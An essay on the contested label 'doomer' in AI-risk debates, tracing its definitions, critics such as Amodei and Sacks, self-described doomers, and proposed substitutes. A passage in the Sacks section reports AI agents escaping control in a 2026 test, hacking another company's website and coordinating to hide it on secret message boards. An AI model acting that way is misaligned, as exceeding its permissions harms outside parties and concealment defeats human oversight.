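Yoshua Bengio's view has changed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". A month earlier, Garrison Lovely had listed him among the people interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, perhaps when he was already more optimistic. If "doomer" names a belief, Bengio has simply become less of one, but his change of mind looks more like a defection if the word names a kind of person.

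One of Bloom's readers blamed social media instead, arguing that debates turn tribal on sites where people share posts with their followers, whatever words they use. The reader thought giving up "doomer" would therefore make a negligible difference. Twitter may well make debates more tribal, but people arguing about the millennium bug were already dividing each other into doomers and pollies on newsgroups, where nobody had followers.

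The peak-oil forums give Bloom's argument some support. When the writer "Doctor Doom" stopped believing that civilisation would collapse, he titled his account "Confessions of an Ex-Doomer". That title suits someone who has left a group or given up a vice better than someone who has lowered an estimate. But he did change his mind, so being a doomer did not make that impossible for him.

Another reader objected that Bloom's complaint applied to almost every label for a group. Bloom replied that "rationalist" and "effective altruist" are names members chose for themselves and describe broad outlooks, whereas "doomer" describes an opinion on one factual question. New evidence on that question keeps arriving, so people can change their minds often. The distinction seems fair, although the Berkeley researchers who used "doomer" for several linked beliefs might not agree that it stands for only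 one.

### A name other people chose

Bloom thought that in most areas of life, people would find it hostile to keep calling a group by a name it hadn't chosen and mostly hadn't adopted. "Doomer" reminded him of "boomer" in "OK boomer", which nobody means as a compliment. He accepted that a rude name can become harmless, as may have happened with "rats" for rationalists. He would still have had his first objection, because even a harmless label can become an identity.

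The bluntest reply came from a reader who said that doomers were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a significant political programme, so other people would inevitably talk about them and need a word for them. Because the doomers had failed to agree on a name for themselves, the reader argued, their critics had to choose between a name the group would call inaccurate and one it would call rude, and the reader preferred the rude one.

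This explains why critics need some name but not why they need this one, since Bloom's post had offered substitutes, including "AI pessimist". The reader's point about responsibility is stronger, because a group that wants other people to stop using a name has to settle on another one, and Bloom was only one person making a suggestion.

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, dislikes the word and said he tried not to spread it, but he thought that fighting it was "kind of a hopeless battle". He sympathised with journalists, who have to refer quickly to a group that most readers know little about. Stewart was speaking for himself and not for MIRI, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an early 2026 episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates.

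Shapira said in the same conversation that Eliezer Yudkowsky really hates "doom" and "doomer" and considers them a weapon. This account is secondhand, and searches turned up no first-hand statement about the word from Yudkowsky, Bengio, Helen Toner, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra or Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Bengio and Toner gave interviews for Lovely's article, but that doesn't show what they think of the headline.

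### What people at a party meant

When Bloom began writing his post, he assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above 80% or so. Then he asked a few people at a party, and they gave him different definitions:

- someone whose p(doom) is about 80% or higher;
- someone who is generally worried about AI and thinks the problem is a big one, even if their p(doom) is only 5%;
- someone in the circle of researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Nate Soares or Evan Hubinger.

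The poll was very informal, and Bloom didn't record how many people gave each answer. But the guests presumably knew Bloom or each other, and many probably followed the subject. Since they couldn't agree on what "doomer" meant, newspaper readers were unlikely to agree either.

The table applies the three definitions to some public estimates. The estimates are for different events over different periods, so they don't form a ranking.

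| Whose estimate | Figure, event and period | 80% or higher? | Worried, even at 5%? | In MIRI's circle? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 90%, as Scott Alexander understood him in 2023; extinction; no period given | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harlan Stewart | 75%; a future with less value in it than the past; "a couple decades" | No | Yes | Yes, as an employee |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10%; AI kills all humans; ten years | Not on this figure | Yes | Yes, according to Bloom |
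| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20%, or 50% before he allows for other people's opinions; catastrophe; period unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 survey | 5%; extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment; no time limit | No | Only if also worried | No |

Only Yudkowsky meets all three definitions. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he is worried enough to meet the broad one. He doesn't meet the one based on ties to MIRI, because he has spent his career in Montreal. Applying the 80% definition to him would require his probability estimate.

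Stewart's answers varied with the question. Asked for his p(doom), he first put the chance of superintelligent AI killing everyone between 60% and 90%. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone built such a system tomorrow with current methods. When Shapira asked for a single number, using the definition in the table, Stewart said 75%. Stewart works at MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with doomers, but his single number would fall below an 80% threshold, while his estimate for a system built with current methods would exceed it.

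Hubinger is an odd case too, because Bloom named him as a typical member of the MIRI circle in 2023, but by 2026 he was leading alignment science at Anthropic. His figure is a minimum and covers only ten years, so it doesn't show what he thinks will happen eventually.

The broad definition, which counts everyone who considers extinction a serious problem as a doomer, includes many people. Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, as did Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI. By that definition, doomers helped found three of the leading AI companies. The median answer in the survey was 5%, so at least half of the researchers who answered gave a number high enough to qualify, provided they were also worried.

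This is why people called doomers complain of caricature. A speaker can use the broad definition to decide who is a doomer, then criticise everyone in the group for holding the 80% view, including Hinton, who hasn't made that prediction.

Press reports can leave out details of even a precise estimate. Hubinger gave his in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted Hubinger's post in full, including its "more than" sign and ten-year limit. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from the headline but reported that Hubinger considered the current risks low. CBS News's headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*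 (2026), kept "more than" but left out the ten years. These changes are small, but without the time limit readers can't tell whether Hubinger's estimate is higher or lower than Hinton's.

### Whether 10% is already extreme

Someone who uses the word could concede all of this and still defend it. Even if most so-called doomers don't think extinction is likely, a 10% chance that everyone dies is an extraordinary thing to believe. In terms of expected deaths, a one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people is as bad as the certain death of 800 million, and few people would call someone who predicted 800 million deaths a moderate.

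*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) comes close to this argument, but doesn't address whether the predictions are right. Wennerberg, a blogger, writes that a person who really believed in a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year ought to be out of their mind with fear, and finds the calm of AI safety researchers very strange. In Wennerberg's view, Hubinger announced the possible end of humanity in the tone of someone mentioning that many Anthropic employees play the card game Magic: The Gathering. Wennerberg finds Stop AI activists, some of whom chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, easier to understand because nobody could accuse them of insincerity.

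Part of the strangeness comes from the numbers. Wennerberg imagines a 10% to 50% risk within a year, but Hubinger's 10% is for a decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, which is still frightening but easier to live with. The post also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put the chance of AI wrecking ordinary life within a year at about 20%. His figure isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's because he was counting cases where people are alive but can't live normally, for example because a major war has started.

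The defence works against anyone who calls 10% mild or reassuring. It works less well as a defence of "doomer", because a belief can be extreme without being a prediction of doom. Ruth, the engineer who puts the risk at 10%, expects to live to old age, and probably expects younger people to ask her then why anyone was so worried.

It's also hard to see what tone would satisfy the critics. Reporters seem to have called some people doomers because they sounded frightened or dramatic, but Wennerberg calls Hubinger and Shlegeris "prophets of doom" while complaining that one is too cheerful and the other too dry.

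### Why the word makes Amodei angry

Amodei's objection is more personal. He made it in a Big Technology Podcast interview with Alex Kantrowitz, released on 30 July 2025. In 2023, Kantrowitz's newsletter had welcomed the "long overdue blowback" against AI doomers.

According to The Singju Post's (2025) transcript of his interview with Kantrowitz, Amodei's father died in 2006 after a long illness. Within three or four years, the cure rate for the disease rose from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei had gone to Princeton to become a theoretical physicist, and his father's death helped persuade him to switch to biology. After some years in biology, he decided that its problems were too complicated for human researchers to solve on their own. He thought AI was the only technology that could help, so he moved into that field.

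Amodei said that whoever found the cure saved many lives, but would have saved more by finding it a few years earlier. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he told Kantrowitz, citing the claim that he wants to slow things down. He pointed to "Machines of Loving Grace", his 2024 essay on how AI could improve billions of lives. He thought he understood the benefits better than the people on Twitter who cheered for acceleration, and said they had no moral credibility when they called him a doomer.

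This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Amodei doesn't care about the harm a delay would do. But it doesn't show that he isn't a doomer in the mild sense, because people can badly want new cures and also fear that AI will kill everyone. Amodei said in the interview that it made sense to him that AI could endanger humanity as a whole.

He also said he would want to slow down a lot if AI became much more powerful while the methods for controlling it stayed as they were. He was warning people so that this wouldn't be necessary. His anger may have been sincere, but he also had a business to protect. By his account it had revenue of more than $4 billion a year, and investors and officials might be wary of a chief executive known as a doomer.

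The interview did little to change how the press wrote about Amodei. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his anger at the word but begins "The doomers versus the optimists". Amodei had accused Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, of lying about Amodei's motives. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that Amodei was lobbying for rules that would hurt open-source AI and make the technology less safe. The part of the statement that Fortune quoted doesn't include the word "doomer".

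### Amodei's own doomers

Later in the interview, Amodei said that he wasn't a doomer but that "there are doomers out there", meaning people who say they know that nobody can build powerful AI safely. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* also reported this passage, in which he called their arguments "gobbledygook" and their position intellectually and morally unserious. He was equally critical of wealthy people in the industry who wanted no regulation for ten years.

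Amodei used two definitions of "doomer" in one conversation. He objected to being called one, taking the word to mean someone who wants to slow AI down, and then applied it to people who claim to have proved that safe AI is impossible. The two uses don't contradict each other, but a listener who missed the change in meaning would think he was repeating the insult he had just complained about.

He returned to the subject in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates to 26 January 2026. Near the start, Amodei gives three rules for discussing the risks of AI, and the first is "Avoid doomerism". He uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and, more generally, thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way".

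Amodei thinks that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. In his view, they used the language of religion and science fiction, called for extreme measures without enough evidence, and made a backlash inevitable. He allows that many other people had thought soberly about the risks for years. He adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation through AI are unhelpful for basically the same reasons as prophecies of doom.

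Later in the essay Amodei describes an argument that he says many doomers accept: training an AI to achieve many different goals teaches it that power is useful for nearly all of them, so it will inevitably seek power and take it from humans. He thinks people who accept this are mistaking a vague argument for a proof. He accepts a different version, in which AI systems are unpredictable, some of their strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and in a powerful enough system this could threaten humanity's existence. He calls such a disaster a real risk, but doesn't think it is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. He would count as a doomer under Bloom's broad definition but not under his own.

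Amodei's claim that belief in doom is self-fulfilling resembles Michael Mann's charge against climate doomers. Unlike most people who use "doomer" as an insult, Amodei shares the worry about AI, but his charge still applies only to people who have lost hope.

### The reply from people more worried than Amodei

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's use of "doomerism" a slur, or at the very least an attack on people instead of their arguments. He said the same of "quasi-religious", which he thought lowered the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei. He still thought much of Amodei's essay was good, and it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic.

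Mowshowitz also thought Amodei had misdescribed their arguments. Amodei wrote that the usual case for disaster assumes an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal. Mowshowitz quoted Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. Writers use one goal because it makes the example easier to follow.

He found the complaint about science fiction especially odd, since Amodei had opened his essay with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*. Amodei also named his section on AI systems escaping human control after a line from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Still, Amodei could fairly answer that referring to a film is different from basing an argument on one.

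Mowshowitz and Amodei also disagree about what caused the backlash. Mowshowitz blamed a coordinated campaign by powerful economic interests, and people who took their own survival as evidence that the warnings had been overblown. He admitted that the worried side had made mistakes, including the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which he had criticised at the time. Neither he nor Amodei offers much evidence about which cause mattered more. Stewart argued that someone who worries about a backlash against people who warn of extinction shouldn't call them quasi-religious, because doing so adds to the backlash.

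Stewart also complained that Amodei never says whom he means, so nobody can defend themselves. Amodei might reply that naming people would start a Twitter fight, and he had told Kantrowitz there was too much of that already. But without names, readers will probably think of the best-known pessimists, Yudkowsky and Soares, whether or not Amodei meant them.

The word "inevitable" frustrated Stewart most. He said he "would just be relaxing" if he thought doom was inevitable. Most of his optimism comes from the possibility that people will decide not to build superintelligence. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also makes doom conditional on someone building it.

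Amodei may hear "inevitable" because he doubts that everyone can be kept from building superintelligence. He writes in the essay that he can't see how anyone would persuade other countries to stop developing AI. "Everyone dies if anyone builds it" means much the same as "everyone dies" to someone who expects superintelligence to arrive whatever people decide.

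## People who accept the word, and the search for a better one

Liron Shapira knows how much Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes the word "doomer", but he uses it anyway, including about himself. He named his podcast *Doom Debates*, and an interview he gave to another show appears on his site as *How an AI Doomer Sees The World*. In 2026, he argued in the notes for a podcast episode that "AI doomers" were not calling for violence, and referred to them as "we".

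Few people go that far. Others call themselves doomers only as a joke, or put up with the word because they have no better one.

### People who call themselves doomers

In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Peter Clarke, Shapira put his p(doom) at 50% by 2050, meaning a 50% chance that the future will contain less of value than the present. He told Clarke that he says 50% partly to show how wrong he thinks estimates of 0.01% are. In *Why I Started Doom Debates* (2026), a talk to people who make videos about AI risk, he said that anything from 10% to 90% would do, and that only figures below 10% seemed "kinda crazy".

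Shapira uses "doomer" even for people who put the risk well below 50%. He described Geoffrey Hinton to Clarke as "a 20%-plus AI doomer". He also called himself "totally a nuclear doomer", because he thinks there is a 1% chance each year that nuclear war will send humanity back to the Stone Age. At that rate, the risk by 2050 would be about 21%, so both times he used the word for a risk of roughly one in five. But he also used it as if it were a job, saying he might be tempted to be a nuclear doomer if he weren't "doing AI doom".

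Shapira has children and still plans for retirement, although he is more comfortable spending money early than he otherwise would be. When Clarke asked how people who believe all this should live, Shapira found it hard to think of anything drastic he should be doing.

Shapira doesn't seem to have written a defence of the word. He probably likes it because he wants people to argue about the end of the world in public, and a milder name would make the subject sound less urgent. He also seems to enjoy accepting an insult. On another podcast, he said that fearmongering is unfairly criticised, but "you gotta call the fearmonger to deliver some fear".

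James Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, writes in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* that people "derisively (but accurately)" call him an AI doomer. He believes that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans before learning how to give it human values, the result will probably be extinction or something worse.

Miller also badly wants what AI could do for medicine. At 57 he had a stroke, caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain, and it left him in constant low-level pain. His doctors disagreed about whether he should have radiation treatment, which might lower the risk of another stroke over several years. His beliefs about AI pushed him towards waiting, because he reasoned that a risky treatment isn't worth having if AI kills everyone soon, and that a much safer one could arrive within a few years if AI speeds up medicine instead. He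 says AI is "essentially running my life", and he asks AI systems for advice on his diet, exercise and pain.

Dario Amodei rejected the word partly because he wants faster cures. Miller has at least as personal an interest in cures, but he openly opposes AI progress, so "doomer" fits him even if it means someone who wants to slow AI down.

Even so, the subtitle of Miller's essay, which an editor may have written, calls him a "self-confessed 'doomer'". The word "self-confessed" usually implies that someone is admitting to a fault.

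Neither Shapira nor Miller does technical research on AI safety, and searches found no alignment researcher who openly adopts the word in their own writing. Steven Byrnes would be an obvious candidate. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), which Shapira posted on LessWrong under his first name, gives Byrnes's p(doom) as 90%. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he calls a p(doom) of 50% or less "bizarrely over-optimistic", a range that includes Shapira's own estimate. The closest a researcher comes to accepting the word is still the former MIRI employee's remark about probably being a good example of a doomer.

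A memorable name helps a podcaster gain listeners. Researchers may have more to lose, and one who wants a grant or a meeting with a minister may prefer a duller name.

### Jokes and tolerance

At Shapira's talk, the organiser asked the video makers to introduce themselves and give their p(doom). Eight of the nine gave some kind of answer. One put it around Russian roulette (17%, with one bullet in six chambers). Another said 10% to 30%, and added that it was better to aim high, as with shooting for the moon. They were willing to joke about doom, but nobody called themselves a doomer in the introductions, and several said they worked on "AI safety".

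Jennifer Wilkerson, a peak-oil believer, had used "doomers" in much the same way in 2010. A joke lets people acknowledge what others call them without committing to agree with it. It can also make an insult hurt less.

Other people tolerate the word. *The Basic Case for Doom*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes its writer as "not as much of a doomer as some people" and willing to bet that AI won't kill everyone. That phrase, like Scott Alexander's title, implies that doomerism is a matter of degree, and the writer seems neither proud of the label nor offended by it.

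Some worried people also tolerate "doomer" because they expect to call their opponents something equally rude. In one LessWrong discussion, someone asked for a name for the other side as short and catchy as "doomer" that implied exactly as much respect. The suggestions included "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders", "AI maniacs" and "Mary Sues", after the impossibly perfect heroines of amateur fiction. The person who proposed "Mary Sues" admitted it was hard to imagine anyone accepting it "in the same way we accept Doomer".

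### The case for keeping it

One of Ruben Bloom's readers, who preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one, argued for keeping "doomer". The reader's rule was "Thou shalt not strike terms from others' expressive vocabulary without suitable replacement." The reader was not especially attached to the word, and offered to switch once the people it described agreed on another name and used it themselves.

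This seems right about movements, because when people spend heavily to change the law, their opponents have to be able to talk about them. Bloom preferred spelling out what one means each time, for example "people who assign 80+% to Doom". He thought the extra length might even be useful, because it would discourage people from discussing each other when they could be discussing arguments. But a reporter looking into who paid for a lobbying campaign has to discuss people, and will want a short name for them.

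The need for a group name is a weaker argument for applying the word to individuals. Anyone who disagrees with Hinton, for example, can simply describe his views. Critics can also usually call an organisation by its own name, as with Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

The reader who saw a choice between rudeness and inaccuracy was also assuming that "AI safety" was no longer accurate, and others in the discussion weren't sure about that. One asked who else was now using the name and was told that Yudkowsky applied it to fundable, short-term topics connected with "academic-left handwringing". Someone guessed that this meant Timnit Gebru and her allies, and another participant replied that people usually call that work "AI ethics". If so, critics could still have used "AI safety" as an accurate and polite name.

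Another defence of "doomer" is that it describes a real cluster of beliefs, namely that p(doom) is high, that progress will be sudden, and that AI systems will act as rational agents. These beliefs support each other. If progress is sudden, people get little chance to learn from smaller failures. If the AI is also good at pursuing goals, it will resist anyone who tries to correct it afterwards. Someone who believes both has good reason for a high p(doom), and a word for the combination is useful.

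Shapira holds most of these beliefs. He told Clarke that he expects a "discontinuity", after which AI systems will be better than people at steering events and will stop being reliably helpful. But he doesn't limit the word to people who share that view, since he calls Hinton a doomer because of a probability estimate. If even a self-described doomer uses the word this loosely, a critic can hardly expect newspaper readers to take it to mean three linked beliefs.

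### A critic's history of the names

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a January essay in Palladium magazine, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) describes how the movement lost its earlier names. Landau-Taylor, who had spent time around the rationalist community, says most members first called themselves "AI safety" advocates, until people with smaller worries, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, took up the name to borrow its authority. Members moved to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", hoping nobody could take it over, but it didn't catch on even among the people it was for.

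That left "AI Doomers", which Landau-Taylor considered the only widely understood name. He acknowledged that many of the people it described found it somewhat offensive, though some had adopted it for lack of anything better. He said he regretted being rude but used the term throughout the essay.

Parts of this history are oversimplified. The earliest uses of "doomer" about AI that searches turned up came from Yudkowsky's own readers, so it isn't clear that Landau-Taylor is right that opponents coined it. Not everyone abandoned "AI safety", either. In 2026 the Washington Post still called people "AI safety advocates", and Shapira's video makers still used the name for their work. A LessWrong reader marked the essay's claim about moving from "safety" to "alignment" as "Seems wrong".

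The word also matters to the essay's main argument that the doomers have repeatedly brought about what they fear. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference about these worries, and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI. Landau-Taylor thinks the doomers are about to repeat the mistake with the US government. If they persuade officials that superintelligence would be supremely powerful, he expects the government to build it for the military.

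That could be a fair warning whatever he called them. But the charge that "they" keep defeating themselves holds only if the people who inspired the AI companies and the people who now lobby against those companies are one group. Landau-Taylor counts both Pause AI and Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, as doomers. One person building AI while another tries to stop it looks like a contradiction only when both are called "AI Doomers". Several LessWrong readers objected to the idea of a single movement with a single strategy, although one of them still thought the essay was the best account of its kind they had seen.

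### Why the substitutes failed

"AI safety" has been the most successful alternative. It is short, people already know it, and many of those called doomers like it, but it is too broad. Someone who stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice works on AI safety in the ordinary sense of the words, and may think talk of extinction is silly.

Nobody could mistake "AI notkilleveryoneism" for work on medical advice, but it is nine syllables long and sounds like a joke. It is also a poor name for one side of the argument, since accelerationists don't want AI to kill everyone either. Some people who worry about AI had a more serious objection: nobody should talk about it killing literally everyone unless they are confident that it would. The name doesn't fit someone who fears that humans will gradually lose control but survive.

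Bloom suggested "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome quite likely and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it possible enough to worry about, but he wasn't confident enough to tell everybody to switch. One reader pointed out that Gebru and Emily Bender are surely pessimists about AI, though they fiercely criticize people who predict doom. "Pessimist" can also describe a temperament, and a cheerful person may well think disaster is likely. The term would need explaining if applied to Shapira, who considers himself a techno-optimist about the years before superintelligence arrives, or to Miller, who thinks AI could make every human fantastically rich.

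"AI concerned" is gentler, but it isn't a noun, so a writer would have to say "the AI concerned" or "AI-concerned people". It also doesn't specify the concern, so it could describe a parent who worries about chatbots doing a child's homework or an illustrator who has lost work to AI.

The person who used "doomer" for the three linked beliefs proposed "MIRI-style pessimist" instead. Others in the discussion liked the term because it was more precise, wasn't insulting and allowed for other kinds of pessimist. It works well among people who know what MIRI is, but everyone else would need the organisation explained and might then assume that anyone given the label worked there. Byrnes, who expects sudden progress and puts his p(doom) at 90%, works at Astera, not MIRI.

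Nevin Freeman also looked for a replacement and settled on "AI prepper", which at least describes someone who is trying to do something. But most people think of preppers as people who fill their basements with canned food, a group that the peak-oil doomer Paul Chefurka had tried to distance himself from. Stockpiling also has no obvious equivalent in preparing for superintelligence.

### Bensinger's four bands

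Rob Bensinger, who has worked on communications at MIRI, complained in *AI Views Snapshots* (2023) that arguments on Twitter tended to be about which tribe someone belonged to, and gave "Are you a doomer?" as an example. He later tried to replace the word with names for four ranges of p(doom). The table gives an estimate for each. The figures for Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, are as Shapira remembered them.

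| p(doom) | Bensinger's name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2% | AGI risk fractionalist | Ball, about 0.01% |
| 2% to 20% | AGI-wary | Buterin, 12% |
| 20% to 80% | AGI-alarmed | Shapira, 50% |
| Over 80% | AGI-grim | Byrnes, 90% |

Shapira's 50% estimate makes him "AGI-alarmed". The label is more informative than "doomer" because it separates him from Buterin, who thinks humanity will probably be fine, and from Byrnes, who thinks it almost certainly won't. A critic could no longer call all three doomers and then attack them for Byrnes's figure.

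The bands are less precise than they look. Shapira said that anything from 10% to 90% would do, and that range touches three of the four bands. The name "AGI-alarmed" also leaves out that his estimate runs to 2050 and that he counts some futures in which people survive. *Varieties of doom* objects that "doom" mixes up several different ideas. Its writer, who sometimes gave a figure of 12%, would be AGI-wary, but dividing the number into bands doesn't separate those ideas.

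The bands are also wide. The AGI-alarmed band runs from 20%, where the odds of doom are 1 to 4, to 80%, where they are 4 to 1, so one AGI-alarmed person's odds can be 16 times another's. The AGI-wary band, from 2% to 20%, spans a factor of about 12. Notes for an episode in which a guest, Liam Robins, increased his p(doom) explain why going from 3% to 8% is, in Shapira's words, "actually huge". That change nearly triples the odds but leaves a person AGI-wary, while a much smaller change, from 19% to 21%, makes them AGI-alarmed.

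Any scale with named bands has this difficulty, but it matters here because the names are hard to use. Few people could guess what an AGI risk fractionalist believes, and a reader who hasn't seen the table can't tell how much worse "alarmed" is than "wary". The names are also too awkward for headlines. Bensinger also suggested separate terms, such as "AGI variabilist" and "AGI eventualist", for people's views on whether and when to build AGI. Keeping policy apart from probability is sensible, but a full description of one person then takes two unfamiliar names. It would be easier to say that the person "thinks there's a 50% chance of disaster and wants to wait".

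### Whether reclaiming has worked

A group has reclaimed an insult when its members use the word freely and its opponents can no longer do much damage with it. Shapira uses "doomer" freely, but there is little sign that it has become less damaging. Landau-Taylor apologised for the word when he chose it in 2025, and Miller, who accepts it, says that people use it derisively. Amodei was still angry about it in July 2025.

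The women who adopted "doomer girl" in 2020 had an easier job. They were taking over a drawing they could redraw however they liked, and most had no reputation that depended on it. Their version also spread quickly, unlike Doom Debates. Shapira told the video makers that the show was about 1% of where it needed to be and that its audience was 96% male, which he wasn't happy about.

"Rationalist" is a less useful comparison, because the rationalists never had to take that name back from anyone. "Rats" is closer, but it is short for a name its members like. "Doomer" isn't short for anything, so people who object to it can't ask for the full version. People who call themselves doomers still tend to add a joke, or a bracket like Miller's, to show they know the word is rude.

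## How officials and executives used the word in 2025 and 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, probably did more than any other official to bring "doomer" into American politics. In August 2025 he used the word for people whose prediction, he said, had failed. Three months later he accused doomers of paying to frighten the public, and by September 2026 he was suggesting that a researcher's resignation had been staged.

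### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

Sacks posted that sentence on X over the second weekend of August 2025. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) explains that he meant narratives in which one leading AI model suddenly reaches AGI, improves itself very quickly, and leaves both humanity and its rivals behind. Sacks thought the opposite was happening. The best models had similar scores on standard tests, and companies kept overtaking each other. People still had to prompt the models heavily and check their output, and the models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives.

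Sacks at least attributed to doomers a specific claim that some of them had made. A fast takeoff was one of three beliefs that some people in AI safety associated with the word "doomer". But his evidence showed only that no takeoff had happened by August 2025. It also had little bearing on the slower disaster that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen without a single leading model.

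Sacks's August post discussed jobs as well as takeoff, and called "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" as overhyped as AGI. Two months earlier, after a prominent figure in AI had warned that unemployment could reach 20%, Sacks told a conference in Washington that he didn't expect a giant wave of unemployment. The headline of Struyk's CNN article, *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*, paired the label with job loss, although people who expect AI to take jobs usually don't expect it to cause human extinction.

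Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Stuart Russell replied in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". This answers Krishnan well, because a danger 30 years away can still need work now. It answers Sacks less completely, because he also doubted that one model would ever get far ahead of the others. Some doomers had also published early dates, and critics could fairly hold them to those predictions.

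Sacks's claim that AI models need a person to prompt them and check each result has held up poorly. In late July 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of another company, Hugging Face. A later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up on secret message boards, as Futrelle recounts.

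### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. The phrase is a play on "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the close ties between the armed forces and arms makers. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) summarises Sacks's claim as an accusation that billionaires from the effective altruism movement were behind a $1 billion plot.

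Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had written the checklist for doomers in Techdirt in 2023. She had since documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her account, the four had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given by far the most.

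The donors are real, and neither of the people who answered Sacks in Roytburg's article disputed the total. But that total includes technical research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't a budget for propaganda. Spending on persuasion can be much smaller. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, planned to spend $100,000 a month on videos and other content about AI safety, according to a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in April 2026. That is $1.2 million a year, or about 0.1% of $1 billion.

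Sacks cited a poll to show that the money had worked. In it, 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is poor evidence of a few American donors' influence. Comparing Americans who had seen the groups' material with similar Americans who hadn't would be more useful.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not extinction. If he is right, the donors spent a lot of money without making most people worry about extinction. Adelstein also said that when wealthy people agree a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". Their money may be a reason to check the argument more carefully. Weiss-Blatt, who calls the movement "top down", would probably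 reply that the donors still decide which groups exist and how loud they are.

Marc Andreessen had already written in 2023 that some people were "paid to be doomers", and Weiss-Blatt's checklist had included asking for money. In 2025, however, the accuser advised the president. People accused of joining a plot also had to defend themselves, rather than just answer criticism of their forecasts with evidence about AI. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Fortune that the foundation believed in technological progress and supported "nonpartisan" work.

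Sacks also alleged a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Regulatory capture means companies bend the rules to their own advantage. This is a different accusation, because a donor who gives away a fortune for fear of extinction is presumably sincere, while a company that spreads fear to burden its rivals is not. The donors and companies could still be allies, but the donors' sincerity isn't evidence that the companies are cynical.

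By May 2026 some of Sacks's colleagues had started to worry about AI. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was so good at finding ways to break into software that the White House opposed giving it to more companies. Officials were discussing a government review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked under President Biden. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that Sacks's complex now included a growing number of Trump's own agencies and officials. The remark was partly a joke. These officials were mainly worried about hacking, so they would be doomers only in a very loose sense, although Sacks had also applied the word loosely.

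### Huang and Lehane

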